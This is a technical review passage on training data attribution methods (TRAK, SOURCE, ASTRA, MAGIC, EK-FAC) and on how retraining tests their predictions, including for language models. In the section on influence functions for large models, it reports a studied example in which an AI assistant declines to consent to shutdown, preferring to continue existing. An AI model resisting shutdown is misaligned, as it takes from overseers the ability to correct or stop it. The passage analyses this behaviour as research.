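Researchers can hold the randomness of training exactly fixed. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, did this with 32 GPT-2 models, each trained from scratch on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. For each of eight seeds, they trained four models that were identical to the last bit before step 200 of 9,536. At that step, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for three of the models with a row containing a 194-token passage. One model saw a passage about a person whose name appears four times in the training data, one saw a similar passage about an invented person, and one saw random characters. The fourth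 model, the twin, kept its original row. Nothing random differed between the four models afterwards.

The models learned each passage from a single exposure. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen the invented person's passage predicted it better than the models that had seen the other fluent passage, by 0.039 nats per token. The advantage for the real person's passage was 0.044 nats per token. In both cases, the models that had seen the passage gave its tokens about 4% more probability on average, and the advantage appeared with all eight seeds.

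By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either advantage. For the invented person, the experiment could reliably detect a difference as small as 0.025 nats, so the early advantage had probably faded. For the real person, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.079 nats, so the original advantage of 0.044 may have survived in full.

The change in the parameters lasted until the end of training, when the distance between a model that had seen one of the passages and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Most of this distance had appeared by the midpoint of training, and it was nearly the same for all three passages, including the random characters. The models' behaviour had diverged much less. Along a straight line between a model and its twin, the loss rose only 3% as much as it did between models with different seeds,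 which suggests that the twins had stayed in the same low-loss region.

A fixed-seed counterfactual therefore exists in this experiment, but most of the lasting difference in the parameters has little to do with the passage's content. In one set of tests, the largest difference at the final step was between models and their twins on a passage that neither had been trained on. A researcher who compared each model only with its twin could have mistaken this drift for learning. Speck and Shepard avoided this by comparing models trained on different passages.

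The tests of what the models had learned were exploratory. The planned comparison found no detectable difference between the invented and the real person in how the loss changed between a model and its twin. The study also covers only one model size and one early exposure, so it does not show what happens when a model sees a document many times or near the end of training.

### Correcting a score for training noise

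Most tests of attribution methods use far fewer than 50 seeds. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out how much this lowers the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Write the output after retraining on a random subset $S$ as $F(S)+\varepsilon$, where $F(S)$ is the average over seeds and $\varepsilon$ is training noise. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of $F(S)$ across subsets. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the predictions and $F(S)$, averaging $R$ seeds per subset gives an expected correlation of about

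$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

Adding more subsets does not remove this bias. The table shows how it changes a true correlation of 0.6 at the median noise-to-signal ratios that Vary and colleagues measured on three tasks.

| Task | Ratio $\lambda$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Question answering (QNLI), BERT | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
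| Text prediction (WikiText-2), GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Much of the difference in noise may arise because the image networks started from random parameters, while the language models started from a fixed pretrained checkpoint. The ratio depends on the retraining runs, not the attribution method, so every method's correlation falls by the same fraction for a given test example.

Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it. Suppose the variance between runs on the same subset is 3.43, and the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.715 across subsets. Averaging two runs halves the noise variance to 1.715, which leaves a variance of 1 for $F(S)$. An observed correlation of 0.364 then becomes $0.364\times\sqrt{2.715}$, or 0.6. The psychologist Charles Spearman published this correction in 1904.

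Vary and colleagues tested their formula on large collections of retrained models, including 300 subsets of CIFAR-10 with 40 seeds each. They could reproduce a conventional five-seed LDS with between a fifth and a half of the usual number of retraining runs. They derived the formula for Pearson correlations, but the LDS uses Spearman correlations, and converting the results requires assuming that predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed. The conversion was accurate to within 0.006 in their 220 test settings.

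### What noise can explain in the older results

The ratio of 3.43 comes from subsets that differ by thousands of images, and removing one image gives a far weaker signal. If the effects of images simply add up, the variance across random halves of $n$ images is $n/4$ times the variance across single removals, or 12,500 times for CIFAR-10. With the same training noise, $\lambda$ for single removals would be about 43,000. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.003 with one seed per image and 0.09 with 1,000. Sharing seeds between runs or choosing images with large effects would help, so these figures are a rough guide to the hardest case.

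Randomness in training weakens some of the evidence that influence functions are fragile. Bae and colleagues found near-zero cold-start correlations for single images, but we would expect that whether or not the estimates were accurate, unless the team averaged over a huge number of runs. Basu and colleagues mostly used warm starts and high-scoring images, which should reduce the noise, but their ImageNet losses shifted even when they removed nothing. Larger networks can also be noisier, so some of the decline they saw with network size may have come from noise in the retraining results rather than from worse influence estimates.

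A simple check is to repeat the retraining with new seeds and correlate the two sets of results. The square root of that correlation is the highest score to expect, even from perfect predictions, so a correlation of 0.04 gives a ceiling of 0.2. Because K and Søgaard's leave-one-out scores barely correlated between initializations, low scores against a single set of such results are almost uninformative.

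Noise can lower the scores of accurate estimates, but a low score is not evidence that the estimates are accurate. Noise also doesn't explain errors that appear without any randomness, such as the underestimated group effects in logistic regression or the missing effect of the coffee receipt. Nor does it explain why influence functions scored below datamodels when Park and colleagues tested both on the same retrained models. With five seeds and a ratio of 3.43, noise would shrink true correlations of 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.46 and 0.23, so the first method would still score twice as high as the second.

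## Can newer gradient methods predict removals?

Park and colleagues used a weak influence baseline when they tested influence functions and datamodels on the same retrained networks. They applied Koh and Liang's stochastic method to the last layer only, because with more layers the calculation diverged or ran out of memory. Researchers have since improved the solver, accounted for the whole training run instead of only its end point, and matched the formula to the optimizer that developers use. On some tasks the linear datamodeling score (LDS) has risen from below 0.1 to above 0.95, although the highest scores come from tests of a narrower question than the lowest ones.

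### TRAK: treating a network as a logistic regression

Influence estimates work well for logistic regression, so Park and colleagues designed TRAK to turn a neural network into an approximate logistic regression and score the training examples there. They measure the log-odds of the correct class, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. The usual classification loss, $-\log p$, then equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression. TRAK has five steps:

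1. Replace $f$ with its tangent at the trained parameters. The gradient $\nabla f(z_i)$ now plays the part of example $i$'s features.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix. This shortens it from millions of numbers to a few thousand, and roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Score the training examples using the formula for logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a different random half of the data.
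5. Shrink all the scores towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero.

For a single network, the score of training example $i$ for a test example $z$ is

$$\tau(z)_i=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient, $\Phi$ is the matrix whose rows are these gradients, and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class for example $i$. This is still an influence function, with $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ in place of the Hessian. Park and colleagues started from a formula that also divides by one minus the leverage, but dropped the correction because it made little difference in their tests.

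Averaging helps partly because scores from a single network are noisy. Vary and colleagues describe the gain with a formula like the one for training noise. Let $c$ be the variance of the noise in the scores divided by the variance of the signal the networks share. Averaging $E$ networks then gives $1/\sqrt{1+c/E}$ of the correlation that an unlimited number would give. With $c=3$, one network gives 50% of that correlation and ten give 88%. Averaging can't remove errors that all the networks share.

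Training on random halves of the data is meant to deal with duplicates. When a model is trained on both copies of a document, the influence estimate is 0.08 per copy because the other copy is always present. Among models trained on random halves that include copy A, about half lack copy B, and in those the estimate for A is 0.222. The average across the models that include A is 0.151, nearly double the original estimate and slightly above the true effect of removing one copy, 0.133. But the scores for the two copies still sum to only 0.302, while the effect of removing both is 0.8.

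The table gives the LDS that Park and colleagues measured and the computing time on one high-end graphics processor. QNLI is a question-answering task for the language model BERT.

| Task | TRAK | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 in 20 minutes | 0.037 in 20,000 minutes | 0.199 in 2,500 minutes |
| QNLI | 0.416 in 640 minutes | 0.114 in 18,000 minutes | 0.344 in 176,000 minutes |
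| ImageNet | 0.188 in 2,920 minutes | 0.037 in over 100,000 minutes | 0.145 in 525,000 minutes |

Datamodels can overtake TRAK if researchers train enough networks. On CIFAR-10, TRAK used all the layers of 20 networks, while the influence-function baseline used the last layer of one, so the gap between them doesn't show which of TRAK's steps matters most.

Even so, TRAK's scores are low in absolute terms. With five seeds per subset and the noise Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, a perfect predictor would score about 0.77, but TRAK reached only about 0.36 even with 100 networks.

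TRAK does better at finding influential groups. Park and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on a set of captioned photographs. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model from scratch. The model's similarity score for the pair fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 examples that CLIP rated most similar to the pair lowered the score by only 0.11.

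### SOURCE: following the training run in segments

TRAK uses only trained networks, so it can't account for when an example appeared in training or whether training had finished. Unrolled differentiation accounts for both because it follows the derivative through every step of the run.

In the unfinished estimate of the mean, training stopped a quarter of the way to the answer. Repeating that run without the 10 changed the result by $-0.5$, but the influence estimate was $-2.25$. Differentiating through the run gives $-0.375$, a quarter of the $-1.5$ that the influence function gives for a finished run. Like the estimate for the finished run, this is a quarter too small because it is first-order, but it doesn't assume that training reached the mean.

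Differentiating backwards through a training run is difficult because it requires storing the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the largest model on which anyone had done this exactly before 2024 had about 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. They used three segments and six saved versions of the model.

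Let segment $\ell$ have $K_\ell$ steps, a learning rate of $\eta_\ell$, an average Hessian of $H_\ell$ and an average gradient for the example of $g_\ell$. Removing the example shifts the parameters during that segment by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(I-e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell H_\ell}\big)H_\ell^{-1}g_\ell$$

Each later segment $m$ then multiplies this shift by $e^{-\eta_m K_m H_m}$, which describes how much of it remains after further training. Suppose an example appears only in the first stage of training, and the second stage has 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The second stage leaves 0.005% of the example's effect in a direction with curvature 1, and 90% in a direction with curvature 0.01. Adding up all the segments' contributions gives the predicted effect on the final parameters.

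With one segment, the result is close to an ordinary influence function with a damping constant of $1/(\eta K)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ is the number of training steps. For 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the constant is 0.01. Researchers therefore no longer have to choose it by hand.

SOURCE needs about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximate Hessian, or three times as much in a version that averages the parameters within each segment. Bae and colleagues tested it on models with up to 120 million parameters. With scores from a single run, it had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and influence functions computed with EK-FAC. Its advantage held across a range of subset sizes, but every method's LDS dropped sharply when they removed only one example, as we would expect from training noise.

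SOURCE showed the clearest gains where influence functions make the wrong assumption about training. In one test, researchers gave 30% of a set of clothing images random labels and stopped training after three passes through the data. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, which ignores curvature, and SOURCE did best. In another test, they trained networks on one dataset and then on a second, and asked how removing examples from the first would change the final network. SOURCE scores from one run typically beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten.

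### How much of the error was numerical?

SOURCE still relied on EK-FAC, which simplifies the Hessian. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the same influence formula and damping constant and changed only how accurately they solved the formula. Their method, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC with the kind of iterative solver that Koh and Liang used.

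The iterative solver is accurate if it runs for long enough, but it is slow in directions of low curvature because its step size has to be small enough for the direction of highest curvature. If the largest curvature is 1 and the step size is close to 1, then in a direction with curvature 0.001 the solver gets 18% of the way to the answer in 200 iterations and 63% in 1,000. Stopping early has the same effect as extra damping, and it mostly suppresses the directions that the training data barely constrain.

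ASTRA uses EK-FAC's curvature estimate to rescale each direction so that they all converge at a similar rate. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvature in the shallow direction as 0.002 when it is actually 0.001. EK-FAC alone would then give half the correct answer in that direction. ASTRA starts from that answer and halves the remaining error with each full step, so after ten steps the error is below 0.1%. In practice, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, and one step size worked for all the tasks on which Wang and colleagues compared the solvers.

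The more accurate solutions improved the LDS in almost every setting. In many settings it reached around 0.5 for a single network, and it often reached 0.6 after averaging over several. The largest gain was for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, whose averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6. This network has convolutional layers, for which EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions. Averaging also helped more with ASTRA than with EK-FAC, perhaps because an error in the approximate Hessian affects every network similarly.

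To test which directions mattered, Wang and colleagues then discarded the part of the solution in directions of low curvature. The LDS fell substantially on both datasets they tried. A method that damps or discards these directions to stabilize the calculation therefore loses much of the information it needs.

Since only the solver changed, these results show that a good part of the apparent fragility of influence functions was numerical error. Influence functions can also predict some of the effect of removing half the training data, even though the networks violate the formula's assumptions. But the predictions still fell well short of the retraining results.

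### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative without approximations. They first fix everything random about training, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that a given dataset always produces the same model. They then ask what this particular run would have produced without certain examples, a problem they call single-model data attribution.

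MAGIC computes the derivative of the test loss with respect to every training example's weight by working backwards through the run:

1. Start with the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Reload the model and the batch from the previous step, and calculate how the weight of each example in the batch affected the test loss through that step.
3. Convert the gradient into one for the parameters before that step, and repeat until the start of training.
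4. Add up each example's contributions from all the steps.

One backward pass computes the scores of all training examples for one test example. The method saves only a few training states and recomputes the rest as needed. For a run of $T$ steps, storage grows only with $\log T$, and the recomputation adds on the order of $T\log T$ training steps. The saved states include the optimizer's internal variables, so the derivative reflects the optimizer used to train the model.

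Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and on two language models, GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and Gemma-2B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and compared the predicted loss on test examples with the actual loss. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. The best older method scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and none of them did better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

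The LDS declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training data, up to 20%. They attribute the decline to curvature in how the output depends on the data weights, which a linear approximation can't capture far from the full dataset.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (*Bergson*, 2026) wrote their own implementation and repeated the GPT-2 experiment with 400 retraining runs and 50 test passages. TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets.

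| Method | What it differentiates | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The methods rank by how closely they track the training run, but the ranking makes the older methods look weaker than they are. SOURCE estimates an average over random batch orders, and researchers often use EK-FAC for the same purpose, while MAGIC predicts one specific run using that run's own random choices.

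Copying the random choices also makes the test much more sensitive. If the effects of images add up, removing random sets of 1% produces about 1/25 of the variance that removing random halves does. If each run used a new seed, even a perfect prediction of the average effect of these 1% removals would have a correlation of only about 0.11 with the results, given the training noise that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

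### What an exact derivative changes in the argument

MAGIC uses only a first derivative, yet on CIFAR-10 it predicts the result of deleting 500 of 50,000 training images and retraining. A first-order estimate can therefore support a counterfactual claim, despite objections that removal is a finite change and that retraining may end at a different model. Much of earlier estimates' failure in deep networks came from differentiating an assumed optimum near the final model instead of the training process that produced that model.

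This counterexample depends on several conditions. One is that training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. The loss with two valleys shows what can happen when training isn't smooth. For the run that starts at $-0.01$, reducing the example's weight at first moves the end point slightly to the right of $-1$. When about half the weight is gone, the peak passes the starting point and the end point jumps to about 1. This jump can't be predicted from the exact derivative at full weight.

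Many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to adjust theirs. For the language models, they added a small constant inside a square root in the Adam optimizer, a setting that Quirke and colleagues describe as sensitive. Another fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't attribute anything to the data in those steps. An existing model's training run may not have been smooth enough for MAGIC to give accurate answers about it.

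The computing time depends on the number of test examples. For one CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, three to five times as long as training the network. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer than MAGIC for one image, but their time hardly rises with more images, while MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each. Scoring all 10,000 test images with MAGIC would take more than 100 days on one processor. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over seeds would also predict the average effect of a removal. Using 100 seeds would take about 25 hours per test image.

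The tests also removed data at random, and a random 1% rarely contains every copy of a document. In the trained model with two copies, the influence estimate of 0.08 was already the exact derivative, but it missed most of the effect of removing both. Better derivatives do not help when examples are redundant, or when an example's effect appears only when its weight reaches zero, as with the coffee receipt.

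Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly text related to biology questions in a safety benchmark, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the benchmark. After they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retrained, the loss on the benchmark rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. The high-scoring tokens clearly mattered as a group, but the experiment didn't test whether the scores predicted the size of the rise.

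### Errors along the training run

Most methods that follow the training run are less exact than MAGIC. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (May 2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues studied where these methods' errors come from. They removed one example from a single training step, kept the rest of the run the same, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. This is a smaller intervention than removing the example from the dataset if it appears in several passes through the data.

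They separate three sources of error: a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, the approximations in the method, and hardware effects such as rounding, which were small. The most important mismatch was in the optimizer. Earlier formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each update is proportional to the gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which uses running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient to scale its updates. Removing an example therefore also changes the size of later updates.

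Deng's team derived a version of the method, AdamW-influence, that tracks these running averages as well as the parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
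| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the right optimizer improved every result, but predictions could still be poor at a high learning rate. Each step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate over later steps. Predictions for examples near the end of training were almost perfect at all three learning rates the team tried on the MNIST networks, while those for early examples were much worse. This matches the conclusion of Schioppa and colleagues that influence functions lose predictive power as training continues.

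The correlations of 0.09 and 0.205 are far below MAGIC's 0.96, even though both teams held the random choices fixed. One likely reason is that Deng's team did not adjust training to make it smooth. Another is that the efficient method they built on approximates each step's Hessian from the gradients of individual examples, and any inaccuracy in this approximation would be included in the remaining error they measured. They did not test MAGIC, so the study doesn't show how much an exact derivative would have helped on the same runs.

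Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates, without retraining, the error in the predicted effect of removing each example. It adds up terms that grow with the learning rate and with the square of the predicted parameter shift, so the estimate is high for examples whose removal would greatly change the parameters during training. On the two MNIST networks, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. A researcher could use the estimates to decide which predictions to check by retraining.

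The team found that looking a few steps ahead can work better for choosing training data than following the whole run. They scored candidate examples by their predicted effect on validation loss after those steps and chose each batch accordingly. In four settings, this matched or beat choosing the data with scores from a complete run. On MNIST, the best distance to look ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect, but error also accumulates, and at higher learning rates it soon outweighs the extra information.

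## What do influence scores establish about language models?

Following a training run exactly, as MAGIC does, takes several times as much computation as the run itself. For pretrained language models, researchers have mostly used less demanding scores computed from the finished model, and they rarely have the resources to check those scores by retraining it. What the scores establish therefore depends on what retraining each study did.

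### From 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC made the inverse Hessian tractable, but the method also needs a gradient for every training sequence it scores. To reduce this computation, Grosse, Bae and colleagues either scored only sequences that shared distinctive words with the prompt, or computed each sequence's gradient once and reused it for dozens of prompts. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training data, and they ignored the parameters of the attention layers.

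In one of their examples, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it replies that it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the highest-scoring training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this exchange, but little else. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal is sorry to see its crew leave, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The team concluded that larger models generalize more abstractly, and that this kind of role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data, not from sophisticated planning.

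The researchers checked their estimates against the PBRF, using small networks and five prompts for the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC was about as accurate as Koh and Liang's stochastic method and much faster. But they never retrained a language model without its high-scoring sequences, which would have been prohibitively expensive. The study therefore doesn't establish that the larger model would have answered the shutdown request differently without stories like Hal's. They also acknowledged that they had not examined how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

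They also inferred from the size of the scores that the model had learned the completions from many sequences, not from a handful. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none reached 1 for the eight prompts they plotted. But small scores can also come from a few sequences that duplicate one another, as happened in the trained model with two copies of a document.

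### Finding a document and predicting its removal

Later studies of language models test influence scores on two different tasks. One is retrieval, or finding training text relevant to an output. The other is predicting how the output would change if the model were retrained without that text.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 to the answer that a composer, Ida Holm, was born in Oslo. Documents A and B both state this fact. Document C lists dozens of other Norwegian composers who were born in Oslo, but doesn't mention Holm. Retraining gives these results:

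| Documents removed | Probability of "Oslo" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| A | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A keyword search for "Holm" and "Oslo" would rank A and B above C. This is perfect retrieval, but it ranks the document with the largest individual effect last, and the number of matching words doesn't predict any change in probability. A method that scored the documents 0.01, 0.01 and 0.20 would predict the effect of removing each one alone exactly, but it would show C first to someone looking for the source of the fact. Adding its scores for A and B would also predict a fall of only 0.02 when both are removed, when the actual fall is 0.30.

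Most retraining experiments on language models fall between these two tests. Researchers remove the highest-scoring examples as a group and check whether performance drops more than after removing a random group. A larger drop shows that the scores can identify a group that matters, but not that they predict how much it matters.

### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment on fine-tuning data in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a pretrained model, used EK-FAC to score the training examples by their influence on 50 validation examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again with five different seeds. For comparison, they also removed examples chosen at random or by a version of TracIn that uses only the final model and ignores curvature.

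The table gives the results for the largest removals. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a higher number is worse. DROP is a set of reading questions that the model answers in its own words, and RACE is a multiple-choice reading test.

| Model and task | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 300 of 4,656 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
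| 7-billion-parameter model, DROP (accuracy) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, RACE (accuracy) | 2,500 of 10,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

Removing the examples chosen by EK-FAC worsened performance more than random removal did in all three cases. EK-FAC's advantage over TracIn was clear for GPT-2 but small for DROP, where accuracy varied by about five percentage points between seeds. Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters more in longer training, since they fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes through the data and the larger model for only one. The scores estimate an effect on loss, but they can also be used to find examples that affect accuracy.

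The paper's main claims concern pretraining, where the team did not retrain the models. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones for each model. For factual questions, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 highest-scoring documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, but the top documents often showed how to do the calculation, and a document that scored highly for one question about slopes tended to score highly for others.

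The fine-tuning experiments give some reason to trust these rankings, but less reason to believe that the models rely less on each individual document when they reason than when they recall facts. That claim depends on comparing the sizes of scores, and the experiments tested only which examples the scores selected. A direct test would be to pretrain the model again without the documents that explain how to calculate a slope, then ask it the same questions.

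In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did retrain models from scratch, each with 67 million parameters, using a corpus of 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

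For each phenomenon, the team scored every training sentence by its influence on the model's preference for the grammatical sentences. They used hand-written rules to set aside direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the phenomenon. They took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the data, as indirect evidence. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has a reflexive pronoun but lacks the relative clause found in the test sentences.

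They removed these sentences and trained a new model with the same initialization and data order, then tested it on pairs not used for scoring. For all 15 phenomena and all five initializations, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The median extra fall was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4. Removing the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs reduced accuracy less, so the scores did not simply measure shared vocabulary.

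The effect was also specific. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the evidence for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. This is good evidence that influence scores can identify pretraining data that a small language model needs for a particular ability.

It is less clear what the model loses. The largest drops were mostly on phenomena the original models had hardly learned. On one kind of question, the original models chose the grammatical sentence only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues took both the scoring pairs and the test pairs from BLiMP, a benchmark whose sentences come from templates. They note that some removals may have changed the model's preferences for those templates rather than its knowledge of grammar.

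In the five cases with enough direct evidence, removing 60,000 sentences of it also did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But the team chose those sentences at random and left the other direct sentences in the data, where the model could still learn from them, so the comparison doesn't show that direct evidence matters less. The team also didn't test the size of the predicted effects. They divided each score by a measure of the sentence's gradient to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating, and the resulting score no longer estimates a change in the model's preference.

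### Removing a property, then looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues reversed the order by first removing every sentence they could find with a certain property. They trained a second model without those sentences and checked which abilities it lacked, then tested whether influence scores for the original model would identify the removed sentences. Their models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

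Removing the data lowered accuracy on most of the grammar tested. In models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative sentence, fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance. But for sentences like "There are few cars", removal made a large difference only to the models trained on the least data. The team suspects that its filter missed some of these sentences.

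The table gives the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the removed property, using the best of the three influence methods for each property. Each score measures how much more a sentence influences the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. The last column compares the result with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words.

| Removed property | Best influence method | BM25 |
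|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | up to 51% | about the same |
| Words such as "anymore" | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns such as "himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | 35% | lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | lower |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while comparing gradients without correcting for curvature did worst throughout. BM25 scored low on facts partly because the test subtracted the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France". This cancels the words the two sentences share, including "Paris", and leaves BM25 with only the countries to match. It did much better when the team used only the correct sentence.

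The highest recovery rate was for the property whose removal had the least effect on the larger models. Retrieval results can therefore differ from removal results in real models, as they do in the example of Ida Holm. A low recovery rate is also hard to interpret. For reflexive pronouns, Sindlinger and colleagues count as misses many high-scoring sentences that are related, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but links a pronoun to the subject. Dai's team found that removing this kind of indirect evidence can have a large effect, so a sentence counted as a miss might still be one whose removal matters.

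Facts were harder to remove. For each fact that the original model knew, the team deleted every sentence that mentioned both parts of it, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many sentences that mentioned only a rarer part. In the Wikipedia model, accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model trained without these sentences lost 261 of the 3,221 facts, but the net loss was only about 103, so it must have gained about 158 that the original model got wrong. The team suggest that deleting "Warsaw" removes a wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Each model was trained only once, and the two runs used different data orders, so training noise could also explain some of the losses and gains.

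This makes the recovery rates for facts less certain, because the team measured them only on the lost facts. If some of those facts disappeared by chance, the model may not have relied on the deleted sentences. Of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model, 19% mentioned both parts of the fact and 66% mentioned only one.

### Keyword search and TrackStar

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They used it to search all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion parameters, and a separate set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state. They tested it on 5,415 facts.

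The TrackStar study couldn't retrain a model of this size, so it measured influence by taking one more training step on a retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The table compares TrackStar with BM25 on the Wikipedia sentences. The retrieval score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, so it is 1 if that sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

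| Source of the sentences | Retrieval score | Rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52% |

Keyword search was better at finding statements of a fact, but the sentences TrackStar found had more than twice as much effect on the model as those keyword search found, and more than sentences known to state the fact. In the full training data, TrackStar's top passage sometimes didn't state the fact. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was about an orchestra from Amsterdam.

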